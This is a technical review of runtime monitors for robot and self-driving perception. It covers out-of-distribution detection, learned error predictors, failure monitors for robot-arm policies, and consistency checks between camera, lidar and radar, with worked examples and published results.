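$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in Q}\|p-q\|^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\min_{p \in P}\|p-q\|^2$$

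The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A car that returns 400 points at 10 m returns about four at 100 m. A monitor that ignores distance may flag ordinary distant cars or accept a nearby car that has lost most of its points to fog.

Once a 3D detector has turned the point cloud into features, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores work as they do for images, but the choice of layer may matter. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Yatbaz and colleagues predicted which objects two lidar detectors would miss more accurately with activations from earlier layers than with those from the last layer. This result concerns missed objects, not unfamiliar scans, but details that a network discards before its output would matter for both.

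### A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early robot that changed its behavior when its camera images looked unfamiliar. Most robots in unmapped surroundings plan only through space that their sensors have already measured, which keeps them slow. Richter and Roy used a neural network to judge from the camera image what lay farther ahead, and an autoencoder to check whether the image was familiar. The robot relied on the network when the image was familiar, driving 50% faster than a cautious baseline, and otherwise ignored the network and went back to the cautious behavior.

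The robot also collected more training data while driving cautiously. Richter's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes how the system labels this data itself. It can therefore start with no training, treat every place as unfamiliar, and speed up as more places become familiar.

False alarms do little harm to this robot, which only loses the extra speed, but they are more harmful for a car that suddenly slows on a highway. Missed alarms are the larger problem for both. Richter and Roy claim that the system can run in any environment without concern for whether it has had the right training. This seems too strong, because the autoencoder may reconstruct an image well even when the navigation network misjudges it.

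The same approach can also apply to movement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a simulated robot identifies pedestrians whose behavior is unlike its training data and avoids them more cautiously than a robot without this check would.

### Familiar parts in a misleading arrangement

A scene made up entirely of familiar objects can still mislead a vehicle. Sinha and colleagues cite two documented failures of self-driving perception: a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. A detector may correctly identify the traffic lights on the truck, but the car should not respond to them as signals. A monitor needs information about how the objects relate to each other, which brightness and texture cannot provide.

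Large language models have some of this knowledge from their training text, but they are slow. Sinha and colleagues therefore use a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, an object detector describes what the camera sees in words, such as "on the red box" or "on the ground", and a small language model turns the description into a feature vector, or embedding. The nearest-neighbor score then measures how much this embedding differs from those from the robot's earlier, uneventful operation. If the scene looks unusual, a large language model decides in the slow stage whether to continue or choose one of several fallbacks. While it decides, the planner keeps those fallbacks feasible, which generally slows the robot.

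Object detection and embedding together took 53 milliseconds on a small drone's computer. In one flight, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage because it had not been there before. The large model correctly classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. When another drone was already on the landing spot, the landing drone diverted to a second spot.

Sinha and colleagues also recreated misleading road scenes in a driving simulator and tested several monitors on them.

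| Monitor | Misleading scenes flagged | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, object detector | 40% | 13% |
| Text embedding, small model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| Text embedding, larger model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Image embedding (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| Image embedding (CLIP), unseen routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

The text embeddings did well, but the researchers gave them the true list of objects in each scene. A real detector makes mistakes, and any object it misses is left out of the description. The image embedding needs no list, but its result depends heavily on the route. In the main test, its stored images came from the same routes as the misleading scenes. When the researchers stored only images from other routes, false alarms rose from 5% to 57%. Sinha and colleagues explain that these embeddings mix appearance with meaning,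 so an ordinary street that looks a little different counts as an anomaly.

Recording more driving does not automatically solve this, and another thousand hours on the same highway would add little. In the tests on written scenes, accuracy rose steadily as the stored examples covered a larger share of ordinary objects and situations, but only logarithmically with the number of examples.

The slow stage also makes errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet, some dangerous and some harmless. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 flagged 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a fallback. When it had to answer immediately, it flagged only 65% of the dangerous cases. Llama 2, a much smaller model, performed about as well as chance, flagging 52% of the dangerous cases and 46% of the harmless ones.

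The second stage prevents most needless fallbacks but also filters out some alarms about real hazards. As a rough illustration, suppose a fast stage with Mistral's rates passes its alarms to GPT-4 and their errors are independent. False alarms would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, and the share of hazards caught would fall from 95% to about 85%.

GPT-4 also took 19 seconds on average to answer step by step, and the smaller GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds. At 24 m/s, the car in the fog covers about 450 m in 19 seconds. A drone that can hover can wait for the answer, but a car needs a faster model or must start slowing down before the answer arrives. These delays and error rates are for models from 2023 and 2024.

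### Can a machine learn what is unfamiliar?

Every method so far learns from familiar data alone, and there are mathematical limits to what that can achieve. Let $D_{in}$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $D_{out}$ that of unfamiliar ones. The learner gets samples from $D_{in}$ only and must produce a rule *h* that accepts or rejects each input. If a fraction *α* of future inputs is unfamiliar, the rule's error rate is

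$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(h) + \alpha\,R_{out}(h)$$

where $R_{in}$ is the share of familiar inputs it rejects and $R_{out}$ the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of such distribution pairs if one algorithm, given enough samples, gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate with high probability, whichever pair is the real one.

If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, no rule can be perfect, because the same image may come from either. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Suppose the familiar samples have brightness values of 40, 50 and 60, and a new image has a value of 55. It might be a familiar kind of image missing from the samples, or an unfamiliar kind that occurs only at 55. The samples are the same in both cases, so any rule is wrong in one of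 them. More samples narrow the gaps between values but don't eliminate them.

The 2022 theorem for non-overlapping distributions applied to rules of limited complexity and required the number of samples to be fixed in advance. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection remains unlearnable in general even if the algorithm can use any rule and has no preset limit on the number of samples.

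Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs always stay farther than some known distance *τ* from familiar ones. The learner can then use a nearest-neighbor monitor, which accepts every input within *τ* of a training sample and rejects the rest. This monitor never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as samples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is learnable without such a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and the probability density of at least one of them changes smoothly enough.

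In both cases, engineers can calculate in advance how many samples are enough if the familiar data fit into a region of known size. But the number may be enormous. Covering a region with ten samples along each dimension takes 100 samples in two dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which would reduce the number of samples needed, but nobody can confidently determine from the data how many ways they vary.

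Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a gap is plausible between street scenes and photographs of frogs, but much less plausible for fog, which thickens gradually from a haze the training set contains to a density it doesn't.

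### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would not make the robot safe. Guérin and colleagues tested this with image classifiers trained on small photographs or house numbers. They combined each ordinary test set with unfamiliar images: images of new object classes, images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and adversarial images. This gave 54 cases across two networks. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every ordinary one.

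This perfect detector still missed some of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It caught a larger share of the errors when the unfamiliar images showed new classes than when they were altered or attacked, because the network cannot be right about an object for which it has no class. Even with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case.

The 7% should not be read as a typical rate for robots. If the network errs on a fraction $e_{in}$ of familiar inputs and $e_{out}$ of unfamiliar ones, the perfect detector catches this share of all errors:

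$$\frac{\alpha\, e_{out}}{\alpha\, e_{out} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{in}}$$

Suppose half the test images show new classes, so that $e_{out}$ is 1, and the network errs on 7% of the ordinary ones. The detector catches 93% of the errors. On a road where 1% of images are unfamiliar and the network errs on 2% of the rest, the detector catches only 34% of the errors, because most of them occur on ordinary images, which an OOD detector is designed to accept.

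The detector also rejects images that the network handles well. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a classifier was right on 94% of the original images, 80% after moderate brightening and 55% after stronger brightening. A detector that rejects all the moderately brightened images as unfamiliar discards four correct answers for every wrong one. The data don't establish where unfamiliarity begins, and Guérin and colleagues remark that, strictly speaking, only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

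The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows the same problem with a real monitor. They report safety gains and availability costs as shares of all images. The table uses the numbers of wrong and correct detections to convert these into the share of each that a monitor rejects. It compares the monitor based on four image properties with one that checks whether the network's internal features stay within the ranges seen in training.

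| Test images | Network wrong | Image properties: wrong / correct rejected | Internal features: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

Within each condition, the image-property monitor rejects correct detections about as often as wrong ones. It detects heavy fog very well but cannot identify which foggy images the network gets wrong. Rejecting detections this indiscriminately is useful when noise makes most of them wrong. In heavy fog, however, the network is still right 71% of the time, so catching the wrong detections means rejecting almost all of the correct ones too. The feature monitor is better at picking out errors on ordinary and foggy images, but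 it misses most of them. Under heavy noise, it rejects correct detections far more often than wrong ones.

The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors both on unfamiliar images and on the network's errors, and the rankings differed. They also slightly improved monitors that learn the normal range of internal features by first removing training images that the network misclassified. Otherwise, the monitor treats the features of those errors as normal. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

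## Learning to predict perception errors

Introspective perception predicts errors directly, unlike OOD detection. Engineers run a perception system, record where it was wrong, and train a second model to recognize sensor data that lead to such errors. If a network often misjudges the distance to glass doors, the second model can learn to flag them, even if the network's training images contained many glass doors. It can also learn to accept images taken at dusk if the network is accurate on them.

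### Building a record of errors

To label a recorded input *z*, engineers compare the system's estimate *x̂* with a more accurate reference value $x_{ref}$. With the matrix *A* and cap *α* that define a perception fault, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|A(x_{ref}-\hat{x})\|_\infty > \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then train a predictor *g* so that *g*(*z*) approximates the probability that *y* is 1. The input can be a whole image or a small region of it. If it is a small region, the predictor also indicates where the error is. After training, the robot computes *g*(*z*) from its sensor data alone. Its planner can use the result to slow down, ignore part of the image or take another path.

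The hard part is getting the reference values. Labeling by hand would mean going through a large number of images, because errors are rare and the predictor needs many examples of them. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) instead has the robot label its own data. The reference may come from a better sensor viewing the same scene, such as a depth camera that works only some of the time, or from a later observation. For example, if a car measures a parked truck 10 m ahead, it can use the distance it has driven to calculate how far away the truck was five seconds earlier.

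A robot can sometimes find errors without an accurate reference measurement by checking whether its estimates agree with each other. Suppose a parked truck is 50 m away and the network overestimates every distance by half, so it reports 75 m. After the car drives 5 m, the network reports 67.5 m. Its estimate has fallen by 7.5 m, but the wheels measured only 5 m of travel, so at least one estimate must be wrong. If the network instead adds 25 m to every distance, it reports 75 m and then 70 m, which matches the measured travel. The check then labels both estimates as correct, and the predictor trained on these labels learns that such images are safe.

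A perception network gets most of its own training images right, so they provide few errors for training an error predictor. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses one dataset to train a network that labels every pixel of a street image and another to train the predictor of that network's errors.

A predictor can also estimate how large an error will be. Rabiee and Biswas learn a distribution of errors for each input, and apply the method to stereo depth estimation and to visual SLAM, which tracks points in camera images to map the surroundings and locate the robot. The robot can then weight each piece of evidence by 1/σ², where σ is its predicted error. Suppose one landmark puts the robot at 10 m with a predicted error of 0.1 m, and a reflection in a window puts it at 12 m with a predicted error of 1 m. A plain average gives 11 m, but the weighted average is 10.02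 m. Rabiee and Biswas report that their predictions significantly reduced state estimation errors on a real robot.

### A drone in a forest

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng et al., 2016) describes one of the first systems to predict perception errors and use the predictions to change a robot's behavior. A small drone flew between trees at 1.5 m/s, estimating depth from one forward-facing camera. Its planner compared 78 possible 5 m paths and chose the best.

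To collect labels, the researchers also mounted a stereo camera pair on the drone and ran a second planning pipeline on its depth images. They treated the stereo result as ground truth and scored each frame by the fraction of paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged clear or blocked. An error in the depth of a distant tree therefore counted only if it changed the judgment of a path. The dataset had 60,000 images from summer and winter, 10,000 of them for validation.

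The predictor combined a network for still images with one for the motion between frames, because fast rotation disrupts depth estimation from a single camera. It produced a score from 0 to 1, and when the score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning. This gave the camera different images under better conditions, and normal planning resumed once reliability improved.

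In offline tests, Daftry and colleagues discarded the images with the worst scores and measured the depth error on the rest. The predictor's scores were a better guide to which images to discard than the depth system's own variance. They repeated the test with two other depth estimators, and the less accurate one's own confidence was barely better than chance for this purpose. The predictor is also faster, since it can reject an image before the perception system processes it.

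With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average before a pilot had to intervene, or about 11 minutes at its speed. This was farther than it flew without the predictor, especially among dense trees. However, these flights tested the predictor and the emergency maneuvers together. The researchers also had no true depth measurements in flight, so they could not count false alarms.

### Planning around expected errors

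The drone reacts when its current image is bad, whereas a robot that remembers where its perception is likely to fail can plan a route around those places. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents such a planner for a wheeled robot with a stereo camera. Stereo vision finds depth by matching patches between the left and right images, so it has trouble with blank walls and reflective surfaces.

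The first model examines patches of 70 × 70 pixels and flags those where the depth estimate is likely to be wrong. A depth camera provides its training labels. The second model receives only the flagged patches and predicts whether the robot will collide or get stuck. The researchers used two models because a robot makes many depth errors but has few collisions to learn from. A single network trained to predict navigation failures directly from whole images did about as well as the two models in the training environment but much worse in a new one.

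The planner represents the building as a graph in which each connection has a travel time and a probability of failure. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10% chance of a failure that adds 600 seconds, while a detour takes 100 seconds and is safe. The corridor's expected travel time is 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 120 seconds, so the robot takes the detour. It would take the corridor if the failure probability were below about 6.7%.

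Each new prediction updates the map. If $q_t$ is the predicted failure probability on pass *t* along a corridor, the planner adds it to the stored log-odds ℓ:

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} + \ell_{t-1} - \ell_0$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-odds before any observation. With an initial probability of 1%, one prediction of 70% raises the stored value to 70%, and a second raises it to 99.8%. The formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence, but a predictor that misreads a shiny floor once will probably misread it again. The robot also uses the camera's predictions only when they indicate a likely failure, so later uneventful images do not correct the mistake. It might then avoid a usable corridor for a long time.

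Rabiee and colleagues compared the planner with one that counts past failures on each connection, and so can avoid a place only after failing there. Their planner completed all 11 tasks in a real maze and all 20 on a building floor, while the failure-counting planner completed 73% and 80%. In 100 simulated tasks, their planner completed 97% and the failure-counting planner 83%. Their planner avoided 75 of 78 simulated failures and the failure-counting planner avoided 61 (counts calculated from the reported percentages).

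The predictor itself recognized only somewhat more than 70% of each type of failure. The planner probably did better because the robot passed the same places repeatedly and had to recognize each bad place only once. A car that meets a new hazard at speed has only one chance to recognize it.

Later work applied the idea to steering. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a vehicle that estimates how well its perception model handles each region of the image and discards candidate paths near regions the model handles poorly. If no path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

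### Predicting when a driver will take over

A car can rarely back up, so an early warning matters more. Kuhn trained models on recorded disengagements, in which an automated car could not continue and a person had to take control. Average accuracy was 79% for a model using speed, steering and other motion data, 80% for one using the car's planned trajectories, and 85% for one using its camera images. Combining the three models raised accuracy to 89%. The combination detected over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

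At 24 m/s, the car in the fog would travel 168 m in seven seconds, which is enough distance to stop. But the false-positive rate is too high for a car to stop at every alarm. If 100 of 100,000 stretches of driving end in a disengagement, the system would raise about 86 correct alarms and 15,000 false ones at the reported limits. A car could instead respond to alarms by slowing slightly or collecting more data.

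Kuhn also predicted errors for individual pixels and extrapolated them up to half a second ahead. In another system, a second stage re-examined the flagged regions and correctly classified 63% of the road users in them. A car can therefore check a flagged region again before it stops relying on the image.

### Robots with no separate perception output

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The model doesn't output an estimate *x̂* of, for example, a cup's position, so researchers can't compute or label perception errors. They instead train monitors to predict whether the task will fail.

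Task failure and perception failure overlap only partly. A robot arm may locate a cup correctly but drop it because the grip was weak, or misjudge the cup's position and still pick it up. A task monitor can catch the weak grip, which a perception monitor would miss, but it may raise the alarm only when the cup is falling. A late alarm can be acceptable in a warehouse, where the robot can pick up the object again, but it would be useless for a car if the task failure is a crash.

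These monitors also learn from coarse labels. Researchers usually know whether an attempt succeeded, but not when it started to go wrong. An earlier method called SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the many normal steps at the beginning. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor on the policy's internal features with a less demanding rule. For a failed attempt with step scores $s_t$ and a successful one with scores $s'_t$, the training loss is

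$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t + \max_t s'_t\right)$$

Only the highest score in the failed attempt has to exceed the highest in the successful one, by a margin *m*. A second loss term trains the monitor to keep its scores higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The monitor thus learns roughly when an attempt went wrong without needing that time labeled.

Park and colleagues compared this monitor with SAFE and with OOD scores on three robot policies: OpenVLA and π0 in simulation, and π0.5 on a real arm moving cubes. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score 50%.

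| Monitor | OpenVLA, known / new tasks | π0, known / new tasks | π0.5 on a real arm, known / new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% / 51% | 79% / 63% | 68% / 68% |
| Nearest neighbor | 76% / 64% | 58% / 62% | 67% / 66% |
| SAFE (best simulated version) | 82% / 78% | 87% / 80% | 99% / 80% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85% / 83% | 89% / 89% | 97% / 91% |

The OOD scores are modest failure detectors, and on new tasks with OpenVLA the Mahalanobis distance is little better than guessing. A new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot can do it. OpenVLA's own action probabilities scored 49% to 53%, which is no better. The trained monitors do much better, but SAFE's score drops 19 points when the real arm is given new tasks. All these figures are averages over thresholds that Park and colleagues set to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts. The statistical guarantee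 behind those thresholds applies to new attempts that resemble the calibration attempts, and attempts at a new task may not resemble them.

The weakness of OOD scores may partly depend on the test. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated task suite and found that two OOD scores reached 86% and 87% with π0, about as good as SAFE. With OpenVLA, the most accurate monitor combined an OOD score with uncertainty about the robot's actions and reached 81%, compared with 69% for SAFE and 77% for the paper's own monitor. But its alarms came late, on average 81% of the way through a failed attempt, compared with 33% for the paper's own monitor. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the attempt.

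The monitor can warn earlier because it evaluates a movement before the robot makes it. One part estimates the risk in the current image. Another predicts how the image's features will change if the robot makes the proposed movement, and estimates the risk in that predicted state. Either part can raise the alarm.

Some monitors do not need failed attempts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents one that checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree where they overlap in time, and uses a vision-language model to detect stalled progress. Park and colleagues tested the agreement check alone with π0, and its balanced accuracy was 62% on known tasks and 49% on new ones. A robot can follow a consistent plan to grasp the wrong object, so the agreement check alone unsurprisingly misses many failures.

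*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that triggers recovery on a real two-armed robot packing reels into a tote. The monitor receives only the instruction and camera images, so it also works when engineers cannot inspect the policy. It first learned from 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, then from a small labeled set that included reel packing. In 40 trials, it detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and completed 35 trials. The monitor never triggered a needless recovery.

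This is encouraging, but 18 failures is a small sample. The result is compatible with true detection rates from about 59% to 96%, and a monitor that triggered a needless recovery in 7% of trials would still have about a one in twenty chance of triggering none in 40 trials. In a harder offline test on four tasks, the monitor's average precision for failures was 46 out of 100 with 52 labeled episodes, below a competing model's 59. With 100 episodes it rose to 72, the best of the models tested. Failure detection evidently needs more labeled data than recognizing a task's current stage, where the monitor was already ahead with 52 episodes.

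### When the predictor is wrong too

An error predictor is also learned from data and makes errors of its own. Rabiee and colleagues found that most of their predictor's errors occurred where the source of failure looked very different from the training examples. The predictor is supposed to guard against this same weakness in the perception system.

A predictor for the foggy car that was trained only on clear days may have learned that glare and dark tunnels cause errors. If neither is present in the fog, it may return a low error probability. If it catches 80% of errors in conditions like its training data and none in other conditions, and half the car's errors occur in other conditions, it catches only 40% overall. A validation set recorded on the same clear days would still show a catch rate of 80%.

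Sometimes a predictor generalizes well. Daftry and colleagues' drone flagged open ground that it had not encountered in training. But training doesn't ensure this, and the predictor can be wrong with high confidence far from its training data, for the same reasons as the perception network it monitors. Engineers can add an OOD monitor fitted to the predictor's own training data and raise an alarm if either the monitor or the predictor flags an input. This catches some of the failures the predictor would miss, but it also raises more false alarms in new places.

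Rabiee and Biswas have the robot keep collecting labels in the environment where it operates, so the predictor improves with experience. The robot can still learn only from conditions it has encountered, and if a condition such as fog also degrades the reference sensor, the new labels will be wrong. Daftry and colleagues face a similar limit because they treat stereo as ground truth. If both depth systems miss a thin branch, the prediction of a clear path counts as correct.

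After a software update, the perception network makes different errors, so the old record no longer describes it. If engineers kept the raw sensor data and reference values, they can run the new version on the same recordings, recompute the labels and retrain the predictor. Otherwise, they have to collect new data.

A predictor that uses the same camera as the perception system lacks the same information. It may learn that glare often hides things and flag every image with a low sun. But if glare has erased a pedestrian from the image, the predictor cannot tell that street from an empty one in the same light.

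## Checking cameras, lidar and radar against each other

When glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, the lidar on the same car may still measure the distance to them. The car can detect the error from this mismatch, without a confidence score or a record of past errors. But this only works if the sensors don't fail in the same way at the same time.

### What each sensor measures and misses

Cameras, lidar and radar respond to different physical properties of a scene. The table draws mainly on the overview by Possenti and colleagues.

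| Sensor | Measures directly | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and color in each direction | Darkness, glare, bad weather; software has to infer distance |
| Lidar | Distance, usually from the travel time of a laser pulse | Fog, rain, light-absorbing surfaces, sparse points at long range |
| Radar | Distance, direction, and speed toward or away from the sensor | Fine angular detail, echoes that bounce off other surfaces |

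Some of radar's weaknesses are less obvious. *RadarOSV* (2026) describes a radar perception system and reports that the system mistakes pedestrians and cars moving slower than 2 m/s for static background. In another case, the system estimated an oncoming car's speed at 5.3 m/s instead of 14.0 m/s because a slower car beside it was at the same range and almost the same angle.

An object's size also affects which sensors detect it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street recordings and noted which of them found each object. For 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks, only the camera detector found the object. At 10 to 30 m, few laser pulses hit a small object, but the camera still has enough pixels to show it.

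### From two measurements to an alarm

Suppose the car in the fog also has a lidar that can still measure the truck. To compare the two sensors, the monitor needs measurements from the same moment. At 24 m/s, readings taken 50 milliseconds apart differ by 1.2 m even if both are perfect, so the software corrects the older one for the car's movement. It then converts both readings to the same coordinate system. If a sensor sits at position *t* on the car and the matrix *R* describes its orientation, a point it measures at *p* lies at *Rp* + *t* relative to the car.

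Next, the monitor decides which camera object corresponds to which lidar object, often by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. The difference between two matched positions is the residual *r*. Some difference is normal, so the monitor weighs it against the expected noise. If the two sensors' errors are independent and have covariance matrices $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, it computes

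$$d^2 = r^\top (\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)^{-1} r$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, applied to a disagreement instead of an image. If the errors are Gaussian, it follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the threshold. When *r* is a single number, 99% of ordinary squared distances are below 6.6.

Suppose the truck is 80 m away, the lidar reads 80 m, and the standard deviation is 2 m for the camera and 0.1 m for the lidar. The monitor divides the squared difference between the two estimates by the sum of their variances. An ordinary camera estimate of 83 m gives 9/4.01, or about 2.2, and passes. In fog, a camera estimate of 105 m gives 625/4.01, or about 156, and the monitor raises the alarm while the car still has 32 m before it must brake.

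The test also works with a single sensor if a tracker supplies the comparison. A tracker such as a Kalman filter predicts each measurement from the earlier ones. The new measurement minus the prediction is the innovation *ν*, and its expected covariance is

$$S = HPH^\top + Q$$

where *P* is the uncertainty of the predicted state, *H* converts the state into a measurement, and *Q* is the sensor noise. The monitor raises an alarm if $\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu$ exceeds the chi-square threshold. If the tracker predicts 80 m with a variance of 1 m² and the camera's variance is 4 m², a sudden reading of 105 m gives 625/5 = 125.

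But fog usually thickens gradually. If the camera's error grows to 25 m over ten seconds, with 20 readings per second, it grows by only about 0.13 m per reading. The tracker then treats the drift as real motion, as if the truck were moving away at an extra 2.5 m/s, and every reading passes the test. Summing the test values of 20 readings can detect smaller biases, because for independent readings the threshold for the sum is 37.6, far less than 20 times the single-reading threshold of 6.6. This also fails once the tracker's predictions include the bias, and detecting it then requires a sensor that doesn't share it.

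Instead of a single threshold, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, use two. On a small indoor test car, they convert the lidar distance to the depth camera's scale, compute the residual *r*, and set a weight

$$w = \left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\tau_{low}}{\tau_{high}-\tau_{low}},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1 and *γ* shapes the transition. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 m and *γ* = 1, a residual of 0.4 m gives *w* = 0.5. The car then uses the average of the measured distance and a corrected distance. Below the lower threshold, the measurement stays unchanged.

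The correction relies on a forecast from earlier measurements, because estimating the camera's distance directly from the lidar was unstable. Under the strongest simulated corruption, the distance error was 35% lower than with the best of five forecasting methods. However, Tsai and colleagues measured error against the uncorrupted camera signal, so any bias the camera always has was not counted.

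### Checking detected objects against a lidar grid

A monitor can also use lidar without a second object detector. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) divide a 100 × 100 m area around the car into cells 0.5 m wide and use the lidar points to compute the probability that each cell is occupied. They leave out points on the road surface and on structures the car can pass under. Each object that the main perception system reports covers a region of this grid, and the monitor enlarges that region by a safety margin.

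If no cell in a reported object's region reaches an occupancy probability of 0.8, the object probably does not exist. If a cell above 0.8 lies outside every reported object's region, the perception system has probably missed something. A badly misplaced object fails both checks. For example, if a truck is 20 m away but the network places it at 45 m, the occupied cells at 20 m lie outside every reported object's region, and the region at 45 m contains no occupied cells.

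The cell width *c* and safety margin *δ* limit how small an error the check is guaranteed to catch:

$$\Delta x_{min} = \sqrt{2}\,(c+\delta) + \text{allowance for measurement uncertainty}$$

With a cell width of 0.5 m and a margin of 0.1 m, the first term is 0.85 m. In simulation, the check did better than this worst case, catching over 90% of position errors of 0.7 m. With 0.2 m cells, it caught over 90% of errors of 0.4 m. It raised no false alarms until the position noise exceeded about 0.3 m. It took an average of 18 milliseconds on a small processor of a kind engineers could certify for safety functions.

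Buerkle and colleagues created artificial errors for these tests by moving objects farther from the car than their true positions, so the results do not show how the monitor copes with a real detector's mistakes. The monitor is worse at noticing objects that the network places too close, because the enlarged region may still cover the object's real edge. Buerkle and colleagues argue that such errors are typically harmless, since they only make the car more cautious. With lidar data from real streets, the catch rate leveled off at around 90% because some objects were hidden from the lidar. In dense fog, the lidar might not return enough points to mark a cell as occupied.

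### Finding the faulty sensor

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose the camera places a truck at 105 m and the lidar places it at 80 m. If a radar places it at 81 m, the camera is at fault, assuming at most one sensor is wrong. But if the lidar and radar share an error and the camera is correct, this reasoning would lead the system to reject the only correct sensor.

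Engineers distinguish fault detection from fault identification. A car can slow down once it detects that a sensor is faulty, but it has to identify which one before it can keep driving on the others.

Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, identifies attacked cameras and lidars by comparing depth within groups of three sensors. With four sensors A, B, C and D, the groups ABD, ACD and BCD are enough to find one faulty sensor. If A is faulty, the first two groups show a large error, and if D is faulty, all three do. With one lidar and *n* cameras, the method can identify up to *n* − 2 attacked sensors, because at least three good sensors remain and can form a group with a small error. The method can only work if groups that contain an attacked sensor never show a small error by chance.

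Real perception systems have more parts, and their tests are less reliable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents such a system with a diagnostic graph. Some nodes are possible failures, such as a camera detector missing an obstacle. Others are tests, each linked to the failures it is meant to reveal. The graph can also include known relationships between failures, for example that a wrong output means a failure in the module that produced it.

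They tried this on a simulated car running Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's lidar, camera and radar modules each produce a list of obstacles, and a fusion module merges these into a fourth list. Three tests compare each of the six possible pairs of lists, for a total of 18 tests. The tests check whether the two lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles lie within 2.5 m of each other, and whether matched obstacles have the same class. The tests only consider areas near the road that both sensors cover.

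The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. With $f_i = 1$ if failure *i* is present and 0 otherwise, it solves

$$\min \sum_i f_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in \text{test } k} f_i \ge 1 \text{ for every failed test } k$$

along with the known relationships between failures. If the camera–lidar and camera–radar tests both fail, a single camera failure explains both. The method ignores tests that pass.

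The probabilistic method takes into account that tests can be wrong. The probability that a test passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}$$

where $p_{d,i}$ is the chance that failure *i* makes the test fail and $p_{a,i}$ is the chance of a false alarm when failure *i* is absent. A factor graph combines all the tests and looks for the most probable set of failures. Suppose a test compares two sensors that each fail 2% of the time, with $p_d$ = 0.9 and $p_a$ = 0.05 for both. If this test fails, a false alarm is more than twice as likely as a real failure, so the factor graph needs further evidence before it reports one.

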